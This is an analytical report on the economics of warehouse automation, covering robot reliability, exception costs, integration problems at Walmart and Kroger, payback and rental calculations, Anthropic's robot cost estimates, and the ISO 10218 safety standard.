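McKinsey's 2017 estimate for transportation and warehousing puts *f* at 57%. Anthropic's estimate of the physical work robots can do without a space built for them gives a stricter value of 24%. That figure covers the whole US economy, so it may be too low for logistics, where jobs are more exposed to robots than average. The table shows the gap for three assumed values of *u*.

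| Work machines already do (u) | Gap if f is 57% | Gap if f is 24% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56 points | 24 points |
| 5% | 54 points | 23 points |
| 20% | 46 points | 19 points |

A reasonable estimate of the gap is therefore around 50 percentage points if companies can redesign their buildings and work, and around 20 if robots have to fit into workplaces as they are. As long as machines do a fairly small part of the work, the gap depends much more on the feasibility estimate, *f*, than on the uptake figure, so *f* is probably the more useful one to check if time is limited.

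The estimator also has to decide which machines to include in *u*. A conveyor installed in the 1980s saves a warehouse many hours of labor, though few people would now call it automation. Including it raises *u* and narrows the gap. The same types of machine should count in both *u* and *f*, and McKinsey's *f* includes software for office work as well as robots.

At least one measure is in hours, but it is for software. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, estimate that generative AI saved 1.6% of working hours in US transportation and warehousing in the second quarter of 2026, down from 2.0% a year earlier. They survey workers, which makes sense for a tool that helps people do their own jobs. A survey would work less well for robots that replace workers, because those workers may no longer be in the sector to respond.

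Measuring robots by the hours of human work they save would require data from inside the warehouse. For each step, such as unloading or sorting, the warehouse operator would divide the number of items machines handled by the number a person could handle in an hour, then subtract the time people spend supervising and repairing the machines. Suppose robots unload 7,000 cartons in a shift and a person could unload 500 an hour. The robots have done 14 hours of human work, but if an employee spends four hours driving them between doors and clearing jams, the net saving is ten hours. Warehouse software records many of these counts, but companies rarely publish them, and no statistical office collects them across the sector.

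## Reliability and integration in working warehouses

Most feasibility estimates count a task as feasible once some machine has done it. A warehouse needs the machine to do it thousands of times a shift, fast enough to keep up with the steps before and after it, and with whatever comes off the truck, including crushed cartons, torn bags and products the machine has never handled before. Many machines that can do a task can't yet do it that dependably, which is part of the reason warehouses automate less than the estimates suggest they could.

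### Which tasks robots do dependably

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the evidence task by task in February 2026. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, looked at each task's reliability, speed and cost, and at transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without extensive retraining. They considered only robots that sense their surroundings and act without human control, which leaves out most of the programmed arms in factories. They then placed each task on a five-level scale:

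- **Early research stage:** robots have done only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown some of the skills, under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots have shown most of what the task needs, with reasonable reliability, in controlled surroundings.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in real workplaces, but in few places or with a narrow scope.
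- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, to the required safety and quality standards, and have proven their economic value.

Picking and placing items of varying weight and fragility reached the top level. Rivière and Denain estimate reliability in such deployments at over 99%, and possibly 99.9%, based on interviews with roboticists rather than published counts of successes and failures.

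One of the review's two examples is Vulcan, an Amazon robot that picks items from movable storage shelves and puts others away. It adjusts its grip to the object, so it can handle both a book and a bag of sweets. It works at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't handle something. But Vulcan is a fixed arm with very little sideways or vertical reach, and it works in an area closed to people. It therefore suits a building where other robots bring the shelves to it, but would be of little use in a warehouse with ordinary fixed racks. A year before the review, Amazon still officially described it as a test version.

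The other example is the trailer unloader Stretch, whose price Rivière and Denain estimate at $300,000 to $500,000. It is autonomous only while unloading, and it handles only rectangular cartons, so it avoids much of the variety that makes picking hard.

Handling packages on a conveyor was rated two levels lower, as validated in the lab. In this task, just before automated sorting, a worker turns each package so that its barcode shows, flattens plastic bags and moves everything to another belt. The evidence was a one-hour unedited video from Figure, a humanoid robot maker. Its robot succeeded about 95% of the time and recovered from most of its difficulties, but worked at roughly a quarter of human speed. Figure didn't show it handling other types or sizes of package.

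Rivière and Denain do not consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But even over 20 hours, a robot needs at least 40% of human speed to match one worker's eight-hour shift. At a quarter of human speed, it does only five hours of human work. Long hours also don't help if parcels arrive at a pace set for people, since the conveyor would need four such robots to replace one person.

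### What exceptions cost

Robots that succeed on 95% of picks leave five times as many exceptions as robots that succeed on 99%. Suppose a group of robots attempts 1,000 picks an hour, and a person picking by hand could do 500, so the same work would take 120 minutes of labour. Each time a robot fails, someone spends two and a half minutes walking over, freeing the item, finishing the pick and restarting the machine. At a 95% success rate, the 50 failures take 125 minutes of labour, slightly more than picking everything by hand, compared with 25 minutes at 99%.

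| Success rate | Exceptions an hour | Labour spent on exceptions | Labour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 125 minutes | −5 minutes |
| 99% | 10 | 25 minutes | 95 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 | 2.5 minutes | 117.5 minutes |

At 95%, the robots do nearly all the picking and still save no labour. In general, robots save labour only if

failure rate × time per exception < time a person needs for an ordinary pick.

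An ordinary pick here takes 7.2 seconds. With a 5% failure rate, the saving disappears once an exception takes 144 seconds. This break-even time rises to 12 minutes with a 1% failure rate and two hours with 0.1%.

The result depends on the site. If people could pick only 300 items an hour, the manual work would take 200 minutes, and robots with 95% success would save 75 minutes. Exceptions also take less time if the robot can put a difficult item aside and carry on, or if a person can guide it remotely. Anyone assessing a robot should therefore measure how long exceptions take as well as how often they happen.

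Even at 99%, the calculation may be too optimistic for a small site. Exceptions come at irregular intervals, so someone has to stay nearby. If that person has no other work there, the site pays a full hour's wages for 25 minutes of work. A large warehouse can assign one person to several groups of robots.

Some failures are never flagged as exceptions. If a robot puts the wrong item in a box and no sensor or scale detects it, staff learn of the mistake only when a customer complains. Suppliers should state whether their success rates include these cases.

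A reported success rate should also come with a definition of one success. Many orders contain several items, and a single failure can hold up the whole order. If failures are independent, robots with a 95% success rate per item would complete only about 60% of ten-item orders without help. That share rises to about 90% at 99% success per item and 99% at 99.9%.

### The trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines

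In November 2026, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced a result from working factories relevant to warehouse picking. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the US company Apptronik, sorted car parts on Mercedes-Benz lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in the matching containers. One DeepMind model tracked the whole job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%.

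This goes further than Figure's video because the robot worked on active production lines. The task also resembles order picking, although metal brackets are much less varied than a retailer's stock and don't tear or leak. At 96%, robots would pass 40 of every 1,000 picks to a person. Under the table's assumptions, they would save just 20 of the 120 minutes of labour.

DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept and, according to 凤凰网, did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the task took or how fast the line was running. The number of attempts greatly affects how precise a success rate is. A robot that succeeds 24 times out of 25 has a 96% success rate, but its long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to almost 100%. With 960 successes out of 1,000, the plausible range would be roughly 95% to 97%. Without the pace of the line, no one can say whether the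 robot could have replaced a worker there.

### Buildings, software and breakdowns

Even a reliable robot has to be fitted to a site's building, software, stock and work routines. This integration can take a large share of the effort, and a feasibility score based on one-sentence task descriptions leaves it out.

Connecting software is a common difficulty because the warehouse management system holds the orders and stock records, while each supplier's robots usually come with their own control program. Without a signal that the conveyor ahead has jammed, for example, an unloading robot may keep adding boxes to it. Podwojewski (2026), in *How To Scale Warehouse Robotics From Pilot Projects To Full Production*, advises warehouse operators to choose systems that can exchange data, give staff a shared view of the whole operation, plan for exceptions from the start, and keep adjusting workflows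 and settings after the robots go live.

Linking machines together makes breakdowns more costly. Suppose an unloading robot, a conveyor and a stacking robot each run 98% of the time, and each has to stop when any of the others does. If their breakdowns are independent, the whole line runs

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 94%

of the time. With ten such machines in a row, it would run only 82% of the time. Space for waiting boxes between the machines reduces the problem, since one can continue while its neighbour is under repair. But that takes up floor space, which an older building may not have.

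Existing warehouses have columns, doors and aisles laid out for people and forklifts. In Anthropic's study, half of all physical working hours go to tasks that a robot can do only in a space built for it. Rebuilding a warehouse this way is expensive, and the site usually has to keep shipping goods during the work.

### Walmart's warehouses

Walmart, the largest US retailer, has dealt with most of these problems at once. *For Walmart, Replacing Humans With Robots Is a Multibillion-Dollar Struggle* (Nassauer, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report from October, describes the company's decade of attempts to automate its warehouses. Walmart relies on more than 140,000 warehouse workers and is automating most of its roughly 200 US supply-chain buildings.

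One task that was difficult to automate was "breakpack", taking items out of cardboard boxes to send them out individually. Workers do this without much thought. Walmart and its robotics suppliers wanted robots to sort the goods into bins while moving past employees, but everything they tested either didn't work or cost too much. They eventually designed small wheeled robots that sense motion and obstacles, which Walmart is now installing in more than a dozen warehouses.

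The cardboard shipping boxes that Walmart had used for years were also too big for the automated systems. The small robots broke down too often, and the systems couldn't handle some oversized products, such as big bags of dog food. Shortly before Thanksgiving, robotic arms at a California warehouse struggled with large frozen turkeys (Terzo, 2026, *Walmart's Robots Are Struggling With Jobs Humans Do Easily*). Walmart asked the supplier for sturdier boxes and had nearby warehouses help fill the orders.

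The turkeys show that an otherwise useful machine can fail on a seasonal product. They would barely change the machine's average success rate for the year, but they arrive in large numbers during a few weeks when late deliveries matter most. Walmart could cope because it had other warehouses nearby. A company with only one site would need enough workers on hand to take over.

Sturdier boxes also cost money, which Walmart's suppliers may have to pay. *Amazon and Walmart Are Turning Retail Efficiency Into Someone Else’s Expense* (PYMNTS, 2026) argues that Walmart's automation may require suppliers to spend more on packaging, infrastructure and working capital. If so, Walmart's accounts would understate the cost of integration. A smaller buyer has less power to make its suppliers change their boxes, so its robots would have to handle whatever packaging arrives.

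Walmart also has to convert its buildings while they are in use. The managers in charge said that avoiding disruption to daily work made the upgrades harder, according to ynet's *הרובוטים של וולמארט לא מצליחים להרים שק מזון לכלבים* (2026), a summary of the same reporting. Manufacturing Digital's *What Automation is Changing for Walmart's Suppliers* puts the cost of upgrading one site, in Opelousas, Louisiana, at more than $330 million. The upgrade is meant to double the site's shipping capacity, so part of that money pays for growth. For televisions, furniture and other large items that its sorting systems can't take, Walmart is instead spending $300 million on a separate centre near Cincinnati (Stroh, *Walmart to build Ohio fulfillment center for oversized goods*, 2026).

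The automated warehouses also need expensive staff. *Walmart Running Into Trouble as Its Super-Expensive Robots Can't Handle the Realities* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a claim from the Journal's sources inside Walmart that mechanical and electrical engineers at these sites now cost more than the entire payroll of unskilled workers. This doesn't show that automation has raised the wage bill. If a warehouse used to pay manual workers $40 million a year, and now pays them $12 million and its engineers $15 million, the engineers cost more than the manual workers but the total has fallen by about a third. If the manual payroll had fallen only to $20 million and the engineers cost $25 million, the total would have risen. Telling which example is closer to the truth would require the payroll from before the change and the number of cases shipped in both periods.

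Walmart's managers describe these problems as a phase of the automation work. Rob Montgomery, who runs the company's US supply-chain operations, told the Journal, "We are kind of in this peak complexity." The company said in a reply, "New technology is never perfect on day one" (quoted in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Executives expect automation to reduce manual jobs in the long run, with most of the remaining staff managing or maintaining equipment. They don't foresee layoffs, because many workers leave each year, and they say that rising sales may keep staffing at a similar level.

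The company's record gives this view some support. In 2023, Walmart expected 65% of its US stores to be able to receive goods from automated regional centres by early 2026, according to Axios' *Walmart defines timeline for automation push* (2023). Retail Brew's *Walmart’s investment in automation is set to peak in the coming year* (2026) reported in February that 60% of stores were receiving automated freight, and that half the volume at Walmart's e-commerce centres was automated. If the two store figures measure the same thing, Walmart came within five percentage points of a three-year target. However, a store counts even if machines prepare only some of its deliveries, and goods that pass through an automated system may still need people at several steps. The machines are in wide use, but these figures don't measure how many hours of work they save.

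Three weeks after the Journal's report, Walmart committed about $6 billion more to Symbotic, which supplies much of its warehouse automation. EconoTimes' *Walmart Commits About $6 Billion to Expanded Symbotic Automation Agreement* (2026) dates the agreement to October 29 and lists a $125 million development programme as part of it. The deal covers 25 regional distribution centres, and Newsroom America reports that the development money is for picking, racking and the flow of stock. Walmart evidently expects the problems to be solvable, but its spending on further development of picking suggests that it doesn't consider the current machines good enough.

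### Whether general-purpose robot models can reduce the work

Robotics companies offer robot foundation models and humanoids as an answer to cases like Walmart's. Engineers have traditionally programmed each robot for one task and arranged the surroundings to suit it. A foundation model is instead trained on a broad range of data, such as images, text and recordings of robots at work, and then adapted to a particular job. If one model could learn a new product or task from a few examples, a warehouse would need less custom engineering. A humanoid might also fit into a building designed for people, although it would still have to exchange data with the site's software.

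There is good evidence that broad training helps. Rivière and Denain cite a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, which ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. After some adaptation, the broadly trained model matched or beat single-task models on nearly all tasks. DeepMind's models have also improved quickly. In the company's tests on more than 200 tasks, Gemini Robotics 2.5 had success rates 1.3 to 2 times those of an earlier model, depending on the type of task, and worked 20% to 30% faster. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rates rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for moving a hanging cup to a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

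Most of these rates are far below those of the purpose-built machines warehouses use. Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, succeeded in 76.3% of attempts when a humanoid picked things up from a shelf and 45.7% from the floor, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. At the shelf rate, 1,000 picks would leave 237 exceptions. The 96% rate in the Mercedes-Benz trial shows that adapting a model to one narrow task can close much of the gap.

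The main question for integration is how much work that adaptation takes. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of additional training had improved performance considerably, and that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). That is encouraging, since robots often do worse outside the laboratory, but it is a supplier's description of its own product and doesn't include figures from before and after the move. Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new robot body in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, but adapting a model to another robot is a smaller job than getting that robot to work in a warehouse.

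Teaching a robot a new task still takes people's time. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* explains the usual method, in which a person remotely guides the robot through the task hundreds of times and engineers train a model on the recordings. According to Rivière and Denain, the company Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of such recordings for most of the tasks in one set of dexterity challenges, which included turning a key in a lock. That is little time compared with a traditional engineering project, but the robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average, and the company didn't show that they could open other locks.

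Better models would also solve only some of Walmart's problems. They could help an arm grip a frozen turkey or take single items out of a carton, but they can't make an oversized carton fit the system, and they would do little about mechanical breakdowns. A warehouse operator who hears that a general-purpose robot needs almost no integration could ask the supplier how many weeks its first and most recent sites took to go from delivery to steady operation.

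## Working out whether a robot is cheaper than a worker

A robot can do its job well and still cost more than the people who do the work now. To find out whether it does, a buyer has to compare the robot's total cost over its life with what they would otherwise spend on the same work. The result depends heavily on how many hours a week the robot runs, so the same robot can be a good investment in one warehouse and a poor one in another.

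### The cost of a machine and the cost of a worker

The machine's costs fall into five groups:

- **Purchase:** the robot, its gripper, and any conveyors and safety fencing.
- **Integration:** engineering, software connections, changes to the building, testing, and lost output during installation.
- **Upkeep:** maintenance, spare parts and software licences.
- **Energy:** usually a small item for a robot arm.
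- **Remaining labour:** the people who clear exceptions, supervise the machine and repair it, including engineers as expensive as Walmart's.

The buyer also has to estimate how many hours the machine will be used, how many years it will last, and the cost of capital, which is the interest on borrowed money or the return the company could earn by investing elsewhere. The buyer then compares the robot's cost with the full cost of labour, which includes payroll taxes, insurance, benefits, recruitment and training as well as wages.

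The simplest summary is the payback period, the years of net savings needed to recover what an installation cost:

payback period = installation cost / (yearly labour cost saved − yearly running cost).

A hypothetical robot cell (a robot and the equipment around it) costs $500,000 to install ($300,000 for equipment and $200,000 for integration) and $50,000 a year to run. It replaces 1.5 workers on each shift, and each worker's full cost is $45,000 a year. Running one shift a day, it saves $67,500 a year in labour. After running costs, that leaves $17,500 a year, so the installation cost takes about 29 years to recover.

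| Shifts a day | Labour saved a year | Saving after running costs | Payback | Payback if exceptions take back half a worker a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $67,500 | $17,500 | 29 years | Never |
| 2 | $135,000 | $85,000 | 5.9 years | 12.5 years |
| 3 | $202,500 | $152,500 | 3.3 years | 5.9 years |

Going from one shift to three triples the labour saved but leaves the installation cost unchanged, so the payback period falls by almost nine-tenths. In practice, upkeep would rise somewhat with use, so the third shift would save a little less than the table shows.

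The last column assumes that half of one worker's time on each shift is still needed to clear jams and finish failed picks. A cell with this problem has to run three shifts to match a faultless cell running two. On one shift, it costs $5,000 a year more than it saves. Automation can also create work elsewhere on the site. Amazon says its next-generation robotic warehouse needs 30% more people in some roles, according to *Physical AI*, a newsletter by a technology investor (Palihapitiya, 2026).

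Using wages instead of full labour cost is an easy mistake that matters most when the saving is small. The median hand mover's pay of $18.72 an hour comes to about $38,900 for a full-time year. If taxes and benefits add 30%, the full cost is about $50,600. On one shift, using the full cost instead of the wage cuts the cell's estimated payback period from about 60 years to 19. On three shifts, the estimate falls only from 4.0 years to 2.8.

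A payback period leaves out the machine's life and the cost of capital. To include them, the buyer can spread the installation cost over the machine's life as equal yearly payments, as with a mortgage:

yearly cost = I × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) + running cost,

where I is the installation cost, r the cost of capital and n the machine's life in years. With a 10% cost of capital and a ten-year life, the cell costs about $81,400 a year plus $50,000 to run, or $131,400. On two shifts it replaces $135,000 of labour, so it is just cost-competitive. If it lasts only seven years, its yearly cost rises to $152,700 and it isn't. The payback period is 5.9 years in both cases.

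Some buyers want a machine for reasons other than saving labour. It may reduce injuries, or let a site ship more goods without a bigger building. The calculation should include these benefits as amounts of money, preferably taken from the site's own records. Otherwise, a supplier can claim that they make up for any gap between the machine's cost and the labour saving.

### Short contracts and uncertain demand

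Suppose a third-party logistics firm is considering the cell for a client whose contract has three years left. Even on three shifts with no labour lost to exceptions, the firm would save $152,500 a year, or $457,500 in total, which is $42,500 less than it paid. With half a worker a shift clearing exceptions, it would be $245,000 short. The firm might sell the equipment afterwards or move it to another site, but it couldn't recover the $200,000 it spent fitting the cell to that client's building and stock.

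The firm might still buy the cell if it expected the client to renew for another three years. At a 10% cost of capital, the first three years of savings on three shifts are worth about $379,000 today, and the next three would add $285,000. If the equipment has no resale value, the purchase breaks even when the chance of renewal is about 42%. Once the exceptions are counted, all six years of savings are worth only $370,000, so the firm should not buy the cell even if the client is certain to renew.

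A retailer that runs its own warehouse can count on ten years of savings from the same machine. Logistics firms can reduce this disadvantage by negotiating longer contracts, or a clause that makes a departing client pay any installation costs the firm hasn't yet recovered. Under some contracts, the client reimburses the firm's costs and pays a fee on top. If the client also gets the savings from automation, the firm has little reason to risk its own money.

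Seasonal peaks create a similar problem within each year. Suppose a site needs the output of one cell for most of the year and of two cells in the eight busiest weeks. On three shifts, a second cell would replace 4.5 workers for those eight weeks, saving about $31,000 in labour, which is less than the cell normally costs to run for a year. Even if the running cost fell to $10,000 a year because the cell was idle most of the time, payback would take almost 24 years. Temporary workers would cost only about $47,000 a year, even at 50% above regular pay.

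The sensible choice here is to buy one cell and hire people for the peak. That cell would still do 87% of the year's work, so a peak of this size explains only a small part of the uptake gap. A much sharper peak would explain more. Peaks can also favour machines, because a cell that normally runs two shifts can run a third in December, when other warehouses in the area are also trying to hire.

Demand over several years is harder to predict than a seasonal peak. When orders fall, an employer can cut overtime and use fewer agency workers, but it has already paid for the robot. If the buyer of the invented cell expects to run two shifts but gets enough orders for only one, the payback period rises from 5.9 years to 29.

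Suzanne Berger and Benjamin Armstrong, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew on visits to US manufacturers for *The Puzzle of the Missing Robots* (2022) and found few robots in the small and medium-sized ones. Many of these companies make varied parts in small batches for customers who may not order again, so a robot set up for one part could soon be idle.

Their explanation fits the US survey data, in which firms with robots were much larger than those without. It should also apply fairly well to logistics firms with short contracts. But Berger and Armstrong studied factories, and it is hard to tell from interviews how much uncertain demand matters compared with other difficulties of small firms, such as having no engineer to keep a robot running. A large warehouse that handles one retailer's cartons all year has neither problem, so if it has no robots, reliability and integration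 are more likely reasons.

### Kroger's automated grocery centres

The US grocer Kroger earned less than it expected from a large automated network. In 2018 it partnered with Ocado, a British online supermarket that sells its warehouse technology to other grocers. In Ocado's system, robots run along the top of a grid of stacked crates and bring groceries to picking stations. Kroger used the system to fill online orders for home delivery.

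In November 2025, Kroger announced that it would close three of the centres in January 2026 and monitor the rest (Mistry, 2025, *Kroger to close three automated delivery fulfillment sites, incur $2.6 billion charge*, Reuters). The three were in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida. Five others, in Ohio, Texas, Georgia, Colorado and Michigan, were to stay open (Retail Customer Experience, 2025).

Kroger expected an impairment charge of about $2.6 billion. An impairment is a cut to the recorded value of something a company owns, made when the company no longer expects to earn that value back. Kroger attributed the charge to both the closures and the "automated fulfillment network not meeting financial expectations", in an announcement reposted by Retail IT Insights (2025), so the figure covers more than the three failed buildings. Most of an impairment usually reflects money already spent rather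 than new spending. The charge turned the quarter's result into an operating loss of $1.54 billion on sales of $33.9 billion, according to The Shelby Report (2025). Without it, Kroger would have made an operating profit of roughly $1.1 billion.

Kroger's decision to close the three centres is more informative than the size of the charge. A company can't recover the cost of building an automated warehouse by shutting it, so it should keep the site open as long as running it costs less than the alternative. Kroger evidently concluded that running these three would cost at least as much as the alternative.

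Kroger's alternative was to rely more on its existing stores and on delivery companies such as Instacart, DoorDash and Uber Eats. Kroger expected the changes to raise its e-commerce operating profit by about $400 million in 2026, with no net effect on comparable sales excluding fuel, according to Blue Book Services' *Kroger updates eCommerce offerings, closes fulfillment facilities*. The cost of picking and delivering from stores rises and falls with the number of orders, while a large automated centre needs a high and steady volume to cover its fixed costs.

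The Kroger case is better evidence about volume and location than about the robots themselves, and it doesn't prove that robots were more expensive than workers at picking groceries. The centres also had to deliver over long distances, and the $400 million covers the whole change of strategy, including the new delivery partnerships. Kroger has kept most of the sites and still plans to use automated centres "where applicable".

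### Renting the robot

Renting, which is becoming more common in logistics, moves much of this risk from the warehouse operator to the supplier. The operator pays by the month or for each item the robot handles, often with maintenance included, and can return the robot when the contract ends.

The supplier still has to recover its costs. Suppose it rents out the invented cell for three years. The $300,000 of equipment lasts ten years and can be used elsewhere afterwards, but the supplier has to recover the $200,000 integration cost within the three years. At a 10% cost of capital, it needs about $49,000 a year for the equipment, $80,000 for integration and $50,000 for running costs, a total of $179,000 a year before any profit.

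At this rent, a customer running three shifts, with $202,500 of labour to save, would save at most about $23,000 a year after paying for the robot. A customer running two shifts would lose at least $44,000 a year. Renting therefore solves the problem of the logistics firm's three-year contract only if the machine is already heavily used.

It works much better for machines that need little integration. If fitting the cell to the site cost only $20,000, the supplier could break even at about $107,000 a year, which is less than the labour saved on two shifts. This favours mobile robots, which a supplier can take to another building, over fixed systems built around one client's goods. With this arrangement, it is also important to check the contract for minimum volumes and for who pays when exceptions are more frequent than promised.

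### Computer vision, an earlier test of cost

Svanberg and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison for a whole economy in *Beyond AI Exposure*, which covers computer vision (software that interprets images). They surveyed people who knew the tasks to find out how accurate a system would have to be, modelled the cost of building one that good, and compared that cost with the wages the system would save.

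Their best-known example is a bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each. Checking the quality of ingredients takes about 6% of a baker's time, so software that did all of the checking would save

5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400

a year. This is far less than it would cost to build and maintain the system. Across the US economy outside farming, Svanberg and colleagues found that only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks were for work that businesses would find worth automating at the costs of the time.

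The result depends largely on scale, as it does for the hypothetical robot cell. The software costs about the same to develop whether it checks ingredients for five bakers or 5,000, so the share would be much higher if one supplier developed a system and sold it to many companies.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a related approach for more than 420 O*NET tasks that involve vision, and considers partial as well as full automation. It measures the difficulty of each task by the number of separate visual judgements involved and the number of possible answers to each. Identifying an animal's species might be one judgement with 500 possible answers, while checking equipment might take 20 judgements with two possible answers each, such as "working" and "not working". The method counts only the share of time that workers spend on the visual part of the task. If a receiving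 clerk spends 30% of an inspection looking at cartons and 70% moving them, the method credits the software with only the 30%.

These rules are useful for robots too, but 中村 (2026) points out in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* that somebody has to build, install and maintain every robot, whereas a company can copy a finished program almost for free.

### Anthropic's cost estimates

For its robot study, Anthropic also had Claude estimate what robots would cost for each job, including purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. According to 中村, the study converts these costs into the yearly cost of doing as much work as one person. This raises the estimated cost of a slow robot, because an employer would need several of them, or would have to run one for longer hours, to match one worker.

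Hand packing is one of the few jobs in which the robot is cheaper. The study estimates that a year of the work costs $45,400 with a robot and $49,000 with people. The $49,000 probably includes taxes and benefits as well as wages, since the median hand mover earns about $38,900 for a full-time year, and adding about a quarter for taxes and benefits would bring that to about $49,000.

Most other work is much further from breaking even. Dishwashing by robot costs more than three times as much as dishwashing by people. For welding jobs, robots cost about five times as much as people, according to 최, although robots with cameras can already weld. The high cost comes from the rest of the job, which includes moving large parts, climbing ladders and inspecting the finished work.

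This is why Anthropic estimates that, of all the hours of work robots could do, they could do only 0.3% as cheaply as people.

The study also estimates that if robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, as they have in the past, robots would take around 40 years to become cost-competitive for 10% of work.

| Fall in robot costs | Share of US working hours where robots are cost-competitive | Time needed at 3% a year |
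|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | None |
| 20% | 0.8% | About 7 years |
| 70% | 10% | About 40 years |

In Anthropic's fastest scenario, costs fall up to four times as quickly and the share reaches 10% around 2040, according to Palihapitiya. An average cost decline of about 8% a year would be enough to reach 10% by then.

### Testing the estimates

The 0.3% figure depends on Claude's cost estimates. Lyu and Thompson found that language models often rank things in a sensible order but get the actual values wrong, and the values determine which jobs count toward the 0.3%. If a robot for hand packing cost 8% more, people would be cheaper. The United States has roughly 600,000 hand packers, somewhat under 0.4% of its workers, so this occupation may account for most of the 0.3%.

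The broader conclusion, that the share is very small, is much less sensitive to errors in the cost estimates. If Claude overestimated every robot's cost by a quarter, the correct costs would be 20% lower and the share would be 0.8%, which is nearly three times the headline figure but still small. For the correct share to be 10%, the estimates would have to be more than three times the correct costs. Claude could have overestimated by that much for a single job, particularly where no robot does the work commercially and it had to reason from similar cases. It is less likely to have done so for most jobs at once.

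Pricing a whole job can make automation look more expensive than it needs to be, as the welding example suggests. Imagine a job that costs an employer $50,000 a year. Robots could do 60% of its hours for $20,000, but the other 40% would cost them $60,000. Automating everything would cost $80,000, so robots look uncompetitive. If robots did the easy part and a person did the rest, the total would be

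$20,000 + 0.4 × $50,000 = $40,000,

a saving of $10,000. Many real installations work this way, including those of the trailer unloader Stretch.

A large employer can divide the job more easily. A company with five such workers could give robots three workers' worth of tasks and keep two people. A company with only one would have to find that person other useful work or keep paying for idle time. The whole-job calculation therefore understates the case for robots in a big warehouse, but is more accurate for a small one.

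The 0.3% is an economy-wide average that also hides differences in volume, so it shouldn't be used as a figure for warehouses. Symbotic's warehouse systems brought in about $2.8 billion in the year through September 2026, according to Palihapitiya, and Amazon has more than a million robots. These buyers presumably expect to make money. Their sites are large and run long hours, and some of what they buy adds speed or storage space. Workers' job descriptions also leave out work that machines have already taken over, so a study based on them mostly estimates the cost of automating the remaining work. An Anthropic representative quoted by 최 expects physical automation to appear first in areas such as transport and logistics, where robots are already used.

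The forecast of 40 years is the least certain result because it extends a past trend for decades. If robot prices fell by 6% a year instead of 3%, the 70% reduction would take just under 20 years. The calculation also holds wages and the content of jobs fixed. If labour costs instead rose by 1% a year, robots would reach the same cost relative to workers in about 30 years, with prices still falling by 3% a year. Anthropic measures cost per unit of work, so a robot that works faster or needs less supervision also counts as cheaper, even at the same purchase price.

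Falling prices give some companies a reason to wait. If the hypothetical cell becomes 3% cheaper each year, waiting a year saves $15,000 on the purchase and about $50,000 in capital costs. A site with three shifts would give up $152,500 in net savings by waiting, so it should buy now, while a site with one shift would give up only $17,500 and is better off waiting.

### Cheaper arms

Much cheaper hardware is already available for some tasks. *Models Matter* (2026), a study of robots that learn assembly work, puts the cost of its one-arm system at about $60,000. The arm, gripper and controller cost $30,000 at 2022 prices, and the study adds a third of that, $10,000, for mounting hardware, safety documentation and consumables. The remaining $20,000 is for setup and staff time.

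One arm running 24 hours a day does about 75% of what a person does in an eight-hour shift, and two arms do 150% to 200%. If a worker's full labour cost is $45,000 a year, one arm would do $33,750 worth of work a year. If upkeep and supervision cost $6,000 a year, the arm would pay for itself in 2.2 years, much sooner than the $500,000 cell on three shifts. The $6,000 is an optimistic assumption, because someone would have to be available at night when the arm needs help.

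The arm works at only a quarter of human speed, so its savings depend on those long hours. In a warehouse open for one shift, it would save $11,250 of labour a year and take more than 11 years to pay for itself. The system also needed no vision equipment, custom tooling or integration with other machines, which industrial installations typically require, according to the study. If these extras added $100,000 to the cost, the arm would take almost six years to pay for itself even running day and night.

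## Laws and safety rules

A cost comparison assumes that the buyer is free to use the machine. Laws can forbid it, make it slower or more expensive to introduce, or make it cheaper to buy. To find out whether a rule changed uptake, we need to compare, for example, states with and without the rule, or the number of machines before and after a change. Several such comparisons exist for driverless trucks but hardly any for warehouse robots, so most of what we can say about the robots comes from working out what the rules cost.

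### Robots and people on the same floor

Neither US nor EU law bans robots from warehouses. The main safety standard for robot arms is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025 for the first time since 2011. Its first part covers the robot as the manufacturer sells it. The second covers the finished installation, including the gripper, the goods it carries and the equipment around it. The revision added cybersecurity requirements and incorporated limits, previously published separately, on how hard a robot may press against a person. The US counterpart, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts both parts. Driverless carts and forklifts mostly come under other standards.

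Following the standard is voluntary in the United States. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no rule specifically for robots, but it can penalise an employer who leaves workers exposed to a serious hazard that the industry recognises. A published standard is good evidence that the industry recognises a hazard.

The standard requires a risk assessment for each installation. The company installing the robot lists everything people will do near it, including cleaning it and clearing jams, and how each activity could injure someone. It rates each risk by how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. It then reduces the risks by changing the design where possible, adding guards or sensors where that isn't enough, and using warnings and training for what remains. Two warehouses with the same robot arm may therefore need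 different safeguards, and a warehouse that moves its arm may need a new assessment.

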